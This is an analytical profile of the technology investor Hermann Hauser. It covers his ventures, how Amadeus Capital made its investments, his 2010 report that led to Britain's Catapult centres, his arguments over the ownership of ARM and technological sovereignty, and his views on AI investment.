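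The most valuable was Advanced Telecommunications Modules, which he and Hopper founded in 1993 to exploit work from the Olivetti laboratory. Its networks used ATM, a method that splits all data into small cells of equal length so that a video call never has to wait behind a large file. Telephone companies adopted ATM for broadband, though it did not replace the standard office network as Hauser had believed it could. The company switched to making chips and software for home broadband modems, changed its name to Virata and floated on Nasdaq in 1999. Hauser calls it a $5 billion company, a fair figure for its value at the height of the dot-com boom. In December 2001, after technology shares had collapsed, it merged with an American rival, GlobeSpan.

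NetChannel did less well. Hauser formed it in March 1996, according to Tech Monitor, to offer the web on television sets for $20 a month or less. He chaired it and also founded NetProducts, which had an exclusive agreement to supply the set-top boxes for its British service. InternetNews' *Internet Market Close Report for 1998.05.06* (1998) reports that AOL agreed to buy the "struggling" company's assets that May, and CNNfn's *AOL* (1998) gives the price as $29 million. Some profiles date the sale to 1996, but that was the year Hauser started the company. The British service ended separately when the cable company NTL closed it, according to Chris's Acorns' *Net Products*.

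### How a venture capital fund works

An angel invests his own money and can take as long as he likes, whereas a venture capital firm invests mostly other people's money. Pension funds, companies and wealthy individuals each promise a fixed sum, and the managers call for it as they find companies to invest in. The fund usually has about ten years to sell its shares and return the proceeds. The managers typically charge about 2 per cent a year and keep a fifth of any profit.

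Suppose investors commit £100 million. Fees take £20 million over the ten years, which leaves £80 million, or £4 million for each of 20 companies. Six of them fail. Ten return what the fund put in (£40 million), three return five times as much (£60 million) and one returns 25 times (£100 million). The fund collects £200 million. The investors get their £100 million back plus four fifths of the profit, £180 million in all. Without the best company, they would have got back only their £100 million.

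This is why venture capitalists care so much about market size. A sound company that can never grow beyond a few million pounds in sales is of little use to a fund, because the return on it cannot cover the losses on failed investments.

### Amadeus

By the mid-1990s Hauser was receiving more business plans than he could read. He admitted to Ingenia that he had relied on gut instinct, which had served him quite well but was "not a very professional way of assessing the deals". In 1997 he founded Amadeus with Anne Glover, who had worked at the venture capital firm Apax. New Electronics' *Hermann Hauser, co founder, Amadeus Capital Partners* and Ingenia both name Peter Wynn as a third founder, but Amadeus Capital Partners' *Hermann Hauser* mentions only Glover. Wynn was probably there at the start and left out of later accounts. Hauser wanted to call the firm Cambridge Technology Fund. Glover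 objected because it meant to invest across Europe and not only in technology. She suggested Amadeus, Mozart's middle name, as a nod to Austria.

European investors doubted there were enough good companies to support such a fund. *Encounter with Computing* (Harrison and Macfarlane, 2014) records Hauser saying that all the first money came from America. Some of it came from Microsoft, which was opening a research laboratory in Cambridge that year and reportedly put £10 million into a first fund of about £50 million.

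Hauser told Sharpe that he has three tests for an investment. The market must be large. The team must be good and have at least one star, because a star attracts other good people. Technology, which he loves, "sadly" comes last, because he has often seen an A team with C technology beat a C team with A technology. He does not have to understand the technology himself, as long as one of his partners does.

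Hauser thinks the mistake he is most tempted to make is underestimating sales and marketing, which fits what happened to EO. Experienced managers were hard to find in Cambridge at first. By his figures, people who had started a company before ran 17 per cent of the businesses in Amadeus's first fund, 40 per cent in the second and 70 per cent in the third. Amadeus also introduces its companies to customers and advises them on business models, such as whether to make a chip or license the design. Hauser argues that a company makes this choice once, while a venture capitalist sees it made dozens of times.

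### Solexa

Two Cambridge chemists, Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman, founded Solexa in 1998 to read DNA faster. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases and written as A, C, G and T. The machines of the time sorted copied fragments by length, 96 samples at once, and could read about 2 million bases a day, while the human genome has about 3 billion.

Solexa's method works on millions of fragments at the same time:

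1. Technicians break the DNA into short pieces and fix them to a glass surface. Enzymes copy each piece about a thousand times on the spot, making a cluster large enough for a camera to see.
2. The machine washes the four bases over the glass. Each kind carries its own coloured dye and a chemical cap, and an enzyme attaches the matching base to every fragment. The cap stops a second base from joining.
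3. A laser lights up the dyes and a camera photographs the glass. The colour of each cluster gives one letter of its sequence.
4. A chemical removes the dyes and the caps, and the cycle begins again.

After 25 cycles, the machine has read 25 letters from every cluster. Software then works out where each short piece belongs by comparing it with a known genome. With 40 million clusters, the machine reads a billion letters in a run of about three days. Because the pieces come from random places in the genome and the machine makes errors, reading a human genome reliably means reading each letter about 30 times, or 90 billion letters in total. The first machines would have needed about 90 runs to do this.

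Amadeus invested in Solexa in 2004, when the company was six years old and had not yet sequenced any complete genome. Its star recruit was John West, who ran the sequencing business of Applied Biosystems, the market leader. Hauser says they told West they had a machine a hundred times better than the one he was selling. They did not quite have it yet, and Solexa sequenced its first genome, a virus of about 5,000 letters, only in 2005. But the estimate was sound, as the machine Solexa launched in 2006 read more than a hundred times as many letters a day as the older kind.

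Illumina, a Californian maker of genetic testing equipment, completed its purchase of Solexa in January 2007, paying a little over $600 million in its own shares. By September 2008 Hauser was calling Solexa a billion-dollar company. Illumina's shares had roughly doubled by then, so those paid for Solexa would have been worth more than a billion dollars. Amadeus lists the sale among its successes but does not say how much it made.

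Hauser told Sharpe in 2018 that Solexa had cut the cost of sequencing from $10 million to under $1,000. The Archives of IT summary of the interview gives the reduction as "by a factor of 10,000 from $1 million", which is a slip, because that factor requires a starting cost of $10 million. American government estimates put the cost of a human genome at about $20 million in 2004, $10 million at the end of 2006 and roughly $1,000 in 2018. Hauser's figures are therefore about right if he counts from the first machines and not from Amadeus's investment. But nearly all of the fall came after the sale, as Illumina's engineers packed in more clusters and read longer pieces of DNA.

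He also said that "our machines" do 90 per cent of the world's sequencing. Illumina made a similar claim for years, but about its share of sequencing data. Its largest machines produce a great deal of data, and its share of the machines in use was lower. Hauser has since backed some of the Solexa team again at Evonetix, which is trying to make writing DNA as cheap as reading it.

### Chips, plastic and AI

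Cambridge Silicon Radio (CSR) was Amadeus's first big success. Bluetooth, the short-range radio link between phones and headsets, originally needed several chips because radio and digital circuits used different manufacturing processes. CSR put both on one chip made by the cheap digital process. The company floated in London in 2004 at about £240 million, and Ingenia reports that Amadeus and Hauser "made a packet". Qualcomm bought CSR in 2015 for about $2.5 billion, but an early fund would normally have sold its shares by then.

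Icera, in Bristol, designed modem chips for mobile data. Its chips did in software much of what other modems did in fixed circuits, so phone makers could update the modem without changing the chip. Nvidia bought Icera for $367 million in 2011, a sale Amadeus lists as a success, and closed the modem business four years later. Icera had reportedly raised about $250 million, so over nine years its investors as a group made a return of about 50%, before deducting anything the staff received.

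Plastic Logic was Hauser's most expensive disappointment. Richard Friend and Henning Sirringhaus of the Cavendish had learned to print plastic transistors, which allowed a screen without heavy, breakable glass. Hauser helped set up the company in 2000. In September 2008 he told Macfarlane that it had raised $200 million and was about to open a factory in Dresden. He wrongly described the factory as the first in fifty years to mass-produce a new semiconductor; manufacturers had been making gallium arsenide chips for mobile phones for years. The product was an electronic reader with an 11-inch screen. The chief executive had run a $10 billion business at Hewlett-Packard, which made him the most senior person Hauser had ever hired.

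Plastic Logic did well on two of Hauser's three tests, team and technology, and electronic reading became a large market, but the company was too slow. It announced its reader in January 2010 at prices from $649, the same month Apple announced the iPad at $499. Plastic Logic cancelled the reader that summer before delivering any. A Russian state fund later put in more money, but the company gave up making readers in 2012 and eventually split in two. The original investors probably lost most of their money.

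Two of Icera's founders, Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles, later founded Graphcore, which designed a chip for artificial intelligence. AI programs spend much of their time moving numbers between processor and memory, so Graphcore built more than a thousand small processors into one chip and gave each its own memory. Amadeus Capital Partners' current profile of Hauser does not mention Graphcore, but an older one names him as the firm's representative there and lists the $222 million Graphcore raised in December 2020, which valued it at nearly $2.8 billion. Customers stayed with Nvidia, whose software they already used, and Graphcore's sales in 2022 were only $2.7 million. SoftBank, the Japanese owner of ARM, bought Graphcore in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, less than the roughly $700 million that investors had put in.

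Hauser remains enthusiastic about AI. He told Research Live's *Hermann Hauser in Seven* that Prowler.io, since renamed Secondmind, had probably the most talent of any AI company in Britain. Amadeus has also backed two Cambridge quantum computing companies, Riverlane and Nu Quantum. Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which are very prone to errors, and Riverlane develops chips and software to find and correct these errors as they happen. Nu Quantum uses single particles of light to connect small quantum processors into a larger machine. Neither company has yet been sold or floated, so it isn't clear what Amadeus's stakes are worth.

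### Did the winners pay for the losers?

Hauser told Macfarlane that about 30 per cent of companies never make it. That is a believable estimate of how many close down, but it is much too low for how many lose money for their investors. American figures suggest that about two thirds of venture investments return less than they cost, because many companies survive or find a buyer at a disappointing price. Graphcore, for example, still exists as part of SoftBank, but its investors as a group lost money.

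A company's sale price is not enough to work out what Amadeus made or lost on it, because returns also depend on when an investor bought, at what price and on what terms. Someone who bought into Graphcore in 2016 paid far less per share than someone who joined in 2020, but later investors often have the right to be paid first. CSR and Solexa could have covered several failures on the scale of Plastic Logic, depending on how much of each company Amadeus owned and when it sold. Amadeus does not publish its funds' returns. New Electronics gives £460 million under management at one point, but that is the money investors had entrusted to the firm, not what they got back.

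## What has Hauser done in public life, and what does he argue for now?

In 1998, a year after starting Amadeus, Hauser helped to found the Cambridge Network. The other founders included Alec Broers, the university's vice-chancellor, and David Cleevely, who ran a telecommunications consultancy. Companies and university departments pay to join in return for meetings, training and a place to advertise jobs. The network also makes introductions, so a start-up looking for a chemist or a finance director can find one nearby. In 2010 Hauser took on a different problem for the government, which was that few people would fund the stage between a promising experiment and something a company could sell.

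### The 2010 review

In January 2010 Peter Mandelson, the Labour business secretary, commissioned Hauser to find out how other countries handled this stage. Hauser's report, *The Current and Future Role of Technology and Innovation Centres*, came out that March. It uses technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale on which NASA and defence ministries rate how close an invention is to everyday use. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principle. Around the middle of the scale the invention works in a laboratory, and at level 7 a prototype works in real conditions. Universities cover the low levels, and companies cover the high ones.

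The difficulty lies in between. Printing one plastic transistor in a laboratory, for instance, does not show that a factory could print millions that all work. Testing that requires a pilot production line, which few research grants would cover and few start-ups could afford. Hauser reported that venture capitalists and business angels invest very little in this stage because it carries the highest financial risk, and that usually only the very largest companies pay for it themselves. In his foreword he wrote that a company's success depends mostly on the quality of its team and the readiness of its technology. Readiness is not one of the three investment tests he later gave Sharpe, though the histories of EO and Plastic Logic suggest that it should be.

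Other countries had public or partly public centres to do this work. Germany had the Fraunhofer institutes. Hauser credited ITRI with creating Taiwan's display industry and ETRI with making South Korea a major producer of semiconductors. He probably gave them too much credit, since governments and large companies in both countries also spent heavily on these industries.

Britain had centres too, but regional agencies had chosen many of them, with no national plan. An earlier review of the micro- and nanotechnology centres had found the money so thinly spread that their work was "sub-critical". Funders also tended to expect a centre to support itself within a few years, so centres with similar technology competed for the same income.

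Hauser made 14 recommendations. The main one was to pay for a small number of elite national centres, and only in fields that met four conditions:

- the world market was likely to be worth billions of pounds a year;
- British research led the world, and British companies were able to use it;
- Britain could keep a significant share of the most valuable work;
- a centre would help attract international companies and keep them in the country.

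Each centre would get £5 million to £10 million a year for about ten years and earn the rest of its income from contracts and competitive grants. One of the fields Hauser suggested was plastic electronics, in which he had an interest through Plastic Logic, although it was already a government priority.

### From Maxwell to Catapult

A week after the new coalition replaced Labour in May 2010, Hauser explained his plan in London. In his slides for the talk, *Clerk Maxwell Centres* (2010), he proposed naming the centres after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell "because of his useful equations". The slides contrast AT&T, labelled "old", with Cisco, labelled "new". AT&T had taken inventions from its own laboratories to production, whereas Cisco bought start-ups that had already done much of the development. If big companies were giving up this kind of development, somebody else had to do it.

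The coalition kept the idea. *Government invests £200M in technology centres* (2010), the official announcement that October, promised more than £200 million and credited the models of both Hauser and James Dyson, the vacuum cleaner manufacturer. Dyson had written a report for the Conservatives, and having two authors from different political sides probably helped the policy survive the election.

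In February 2011 Andrew Miller, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, warned that the centres must not monopolise the limited public money for innovation, because work done outside them might be the basis of later centres (UK Parliament, 2011). His committee wanted to call them Turing Centres, but the government chose the name Catapults.

The first Catapult, for high-value manufacturing, opened in October 2011, and six more had followed by August 2013. A new Catapult typically got £10 million a year for five years. The annual amount was at the top of the range Hauser had proposed, but he had asked for the funding to last twice as long.

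In 2014 the government asked Hauser to review the Catapult centres, which he had proposed. He judged it too early to measure their long-term effects but thought customers valued them. *Hauser report calls for long-term expansion of Catapult network* (2014) gives his target as 30 centres by 2030, with one or two opening each year. He also wanted to keep the funding model, in which a third of each centre's income comes from a core government grant, a third from business contracts and a third from research projects won in competition.

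### What the reviewers found

The *Catapult Network Review* (2017), by the accountants Ernst & Young, was less encouraging. The firm reviewed about 275 documents, spoke to some 250 people and concluded that the concept was sound but that Innovate UK, the agency in charge, and the centres had put it into practice inconsistently. The Catapults were still "overwhelmingly reliant on public funding", and the network had probably not delivered the benefits or value for money that the government expected.

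EY had most confidence in the manufacturing Catapult and the cell and gene therapy Catapult. It wanted the transport, digital and future cities Catapults to agree a plan for the next 12 months or risk losing their funding. It also advised against opening any new centres until the existing ones improved. The government later merged the transport and cities Catapults.

EY admitted it could not reliably measure the economic effect with the data available, and five years is a short time for this sort of work. But the missing data was part of the failure. In 2010 Hauser had criticised Britain's existing centres for having no common way to measure their performance, and seven years later EY found much the same fault in their replacements. He had also noted that successful foreign centres ran themselves with little interference. The Catapults got this independence, so Innovate UK had only an observer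 on their boards when some of them underperformed.

The manufacturing Catapult's good record is also weaker evidence for Hauser's plan than it looks, because several of the seven centres it brought together were already running before he wrote his report.

The *Catapult Network Review* (2021), from the business department (BEIS), was more favourable. It found that the centres filled a real gap and that the longest-established had achieved the most. It reported that they had supported more than 8,000 small and medium-sized companies and directed over £2.5 billion of public and private investment. These figures came from the network's own brochure, and they measure activity without showing how much of it would have happened anyway. Britain had nine Catapults by then and was far from on course for 30.

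### Honours and present positions

Hauser received an honorary CBE in 2001 for his service to British enterprise. The Royal Society elected him a fellow in 2012, presumably for what he had done with other people's research, as he had published little of his own since his doctorate. In 2015 he received an honorary knighthood (KBE) for services to engineering and industry. The CBE and KBE are honorary because he is not a British citizen, which is also why he does not have the title "Sir".

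His present position at Amadeus is less clear. An undated biography on the European Commission's website calls him co-founder and venture partner of Amadeus Capital Partners. A venture partner usually finds and advises companies without running the fund day to day. Computer Weekly's *SXSW 26* (2026), a report of a talk he gave in London that June, calls him a director. "Venture partner" is the more specific title, and it fits what he told Sharpe in 2018, at age 69: he was "winding back a little bit" but had no intention of retiring.

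He was also on the advisory board of the European Innovation Council (EIC), the European Union's agency for funding new technology, during its pilot phase, which ended in 2021. Some profiles still connect him with the EIC, but the Commission's biography of him lists no post there, so he is probably now a supporter rather than an official.

He founded I.E.C.T., an organisation in the Austrian Tyrol that advises and invests in start-ups. In Cambridge, he was a patron of the Centre for Computing History in 2018, and his family's foundation helped pay for the Hauser Forum, a university building where researchers and young companies work side by side.

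### Who should own ARM?

Hauser's best-known political argument is about ARM, which had grown from twelve engineers in 1990 into Britain's most important technology company. When its shareholders sold it to SoftBank in 2016 for about £24 billion, Hauser called it a sad day for British technology. He also told Sharpe that ARM was his greatest financial success and gave the price as 30 billion, which is about right in dollars. SoftBank paid that for the whole company, and Hauser has not said how much he received.

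The sale had plenty of supporters. SoftBank offered 43 per cent more than the market price, and ARM's board recommended that shareholders accept. Philip Hammond, the chancellor, welcomed it as a sign that foreigners still wanted to invest in Britain weeks after the vote to leave the European Union. SoftBank promised to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and to double ARM's British staff within five years, and it argued that ARM could spend more on research once it no longer had to satisfy stock-market investors. It kept the promise about jobs, but six months after the five years ended, ARM announced that it would cut 12 to 15 per cent of its workforce worldwide.

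In September 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell ARM to Nvidia, the American maker of graphics and AI chips, for $40 billion. Hauser campaigned much harder against this sale, with an open letter to Boris Johnson, the prime minister. PC Pro's *Interview with Dr Hermann Hauser, co-founder of Arm Holdings* reports that he considered the sale bad for both the company and Britain.

His strongest objection was that Nvidia competed with many of ARM's customers. ARM licensed its designs to hundreds of companies, which could trust it because it did not compete with them. SoftBank made no competing chips either. As ARM's owner, Nvidia could have given itself new designs first, or learned its rivals' plans from what they asked ARM for. Hauser also feared for jobs in Cambridge, and thought an American owner would let the US government decide who could buy ARM's technology. He wanted the British government to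 help float ARM in London instead.

Nvidia promised to keep licensing to everybody and to build an AI research centre in Cambridge. Nvidia and ARM argued to the British competition authority that a stock market flotation would leave ARM short of money, because investors would demand quick profits just when it needed to spend. These promises did not convince regulators. The American government, whose companies stood to gain, sued to block the deal, and Nvidia gave up in February 2022.

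Later events have not supported the warning about a flotation. SoftBank sold about a tenth of ARM on New York's Nasdaq exchange in September 2023, valuing the company at about $54 billion. By 2024 ARM was worth around $150 billion, according to Acquired's *How ARM Became the World's Default Chip Architecture*.

### New York or London?

Hauser would have preferred London, and so would the British government, which had lobbied for at least a joint listing. ARM's management decided that New York alone was best for the company. American investors tend to know more about chip companies and pay more for their shares, and most comparable companies were already listed there. British rules on deals between a company and its main shareholder would also have been awkward for ARM, which SoftBank controlled.

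In June 2026 Hauser said at the SXSW conference in London that the "saddest mistake" came when "we" offered ARM to Britain's big fund managers at a valuation of $50 billion. The managers had made a lot of money from ARM before, but this time, he said, they all laughed and asked what chance a European company had of growing from there. He said ARM was now worth $410 billion, and that the managers had missed the biggest creation of wealth Britain had ever seen.

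The fund managers did miss a very good investment, but only a small part of the company was for sale. If they had bought every share SoftBank was selling, for about $4.9 billion, they would have gained some $32 billion at Hauser's figure. SoftBank kept the other nine tenths of the company and most of the gain. British investors gave up that gain in 2016, when they agreed to sell the whole company for what was then about $32 billion. Hauser's objection to the 2016 sale is therefore better supported than his complaint about the later one.

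He also said that all 12 "unicorns" he has been involved with (start-ups that reached a value of a billion dollars) ended up in the United States. This is true of Solexa and CSR, but not of Graphcore, which SoftBank bought. Investors like Amadeus are part of the reason companies leave, because venture capital funds eventually have to sell their companies and American firms are often the highest bidders.

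### Technological sovereignty

Besides British ownership of British companies, Hauser wants technological sovereignty, which means being able to obtain critical technology without depending on a foreign supplier or government. He thinks every country should ask whether it has all the technologies it needs to run its economy. At a Bloomberg conference in 2022, he said Britain had "no chance in hell" of achieving this on its own, as reported in The Register's *Arm founder says the UK has no chance of tech sovereignty* (2022). He thinks only Europe as a whole can do it.

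His main example was the software that engineers use to design chips, which American companies largely control. He said Donald Trump had used it as a weapon to make countries, including Britain, do what he wanted. Hauser was probably thinking of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone equipment. In May 2020 the United States barred suppliers from making Huawei's chips with American software and tools. Britain had decided that January to let Huawei supply part of its 5G networks, but it reversed the decision in July, largely because of the American rule.

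ARM's experience with Huawei complicates the case for national ownership. In 2019 ARM suspended work with Huawei because some of its own designs contained technology developed in America, though ARM had its headquarters in Cambridge and a Japanese owner. It resumed work later that year after deciding that its main designs were British in origin. American law could restrict ARM without an American owner, so where a company does its engineering matters as well as who owns it.

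The Register also described the British government as having no discernible technology strategy, while the United States had passed a $52 billion programme for its chip industry and the European Union had proposed one of €43 billion. Britain published a semiconductor strategy in 2023, worth up to £1 billion over ten years.

Hauser told Sharpe he was "distraught" by Brexit. He now puts his hopes in the EIC's Scale-Up Europe Fund, which is meant to help companies too big for ordinary venture capital. The fund has €5 billion, and he said at SXSW that the aim was €20 billion and perhaps eventually €100 billion. But when Britain rejoined the EU's research programme in 2024, it stayed out of the part of the EIC that buys shares in companies.

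Hauser thinks European start-ups lack experienced managers as well as money. A Silicon Valley start-up can recruit somebody who runs a billion-dollar division at Apple or Google, he said, but managers at Rolls-Royce or Mercedes would not consider joining one, and their contracts tie them up for six months or a year. He also claimed that European venture capital now gives better returns than American for the first time in history. Computer Weekly does not report which years he was comparing, and the result depends heavily on the period chosen. Amadeus raises money to invest in Europe, so it benefits if people believe him.

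### What he has said about AI

In April 2018 Hauser told Sharpe that AI, and machine learning in particular, was by far the most powerful tool mankind had ever developed. He said that people could use it for good or bad, like any other technology. He was investing in AI, blockchain contracts and synthetic biology, and thought synthetic biology was probably the most important of the three.

At the time, he mostly wanted regulation of data. He praised the GDPR, the European privacy law that was about to take effect, and said that Google and Facebook "need to be broken up" because a few American companies held too much data. He thought people should own their data, and that a company that wanted to use it should have to tell them and compensate them with money or a service. Facebook could reply that it already compensated its users with a free service, so the change would be to make that exchange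 explicit. Hauser also wanted anonymised data to be available to everybody on fair terms, which would help the start-ups he invests in. Breaking up Google would not achieve that by itself, since each of the new companies could keep its share of the data private.

By 2026 he was talking mainly about money. At SXSW he compared AI favourably with the internet boom of the 1990s, when investors paid for "eyeballs", or website visitors. He said some AI companies had gone from nothing to hundreds of millions in revenue.

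He was more cautious in an interview with CNBC that August. According to The Next Web's *Arm's co-founder says AI will create more value than any revolution before*, he expected AI to create more value than probably any earlier technology revolution, but called it a "rollercoaster" and said that some valuations had "clearly gotten ahead of themselves". He pointed to circular financing, in which a chip maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. If a chip maker invests $10 billion and the AI company spends it all on the chip maker's products, the chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion without any money from outside customers. Hauser thought the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had enough capital to survive a fall in the market. He did not say whether ARM's $410 billion valuation was among those he considered too high, but his case against the British fund managers partly depends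 on it.

He also told CNBC that he had never expected AI to bring "a very fundamental change in the computer architecture". This is a little surprising, since he represented Amadeus at Graphcore. The two approaches he now favours go further than Graphcore's chip did. In-memory computing does the arithmetic inside the memory, and photonic computing uses light. Both aim to reduce the energy computers use to move data. He has a financial interest here too, as Fractile, a British start-up developing in-memory chips for AI, named him among its investors in 2024. Photonic, another company in his Commission biography, builds quantum computers despite its name.

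In the same interview he said that Europe should keep its partnership with the United States but must not become "a technology colony of the U.S." He was worried about AI models as well as chip design software. The United States also depends on Europe, since the most advanced chips require machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. But the Netherlands has restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure, which suggests that even a European monopoly does not give Europe the independence Hauser wants.
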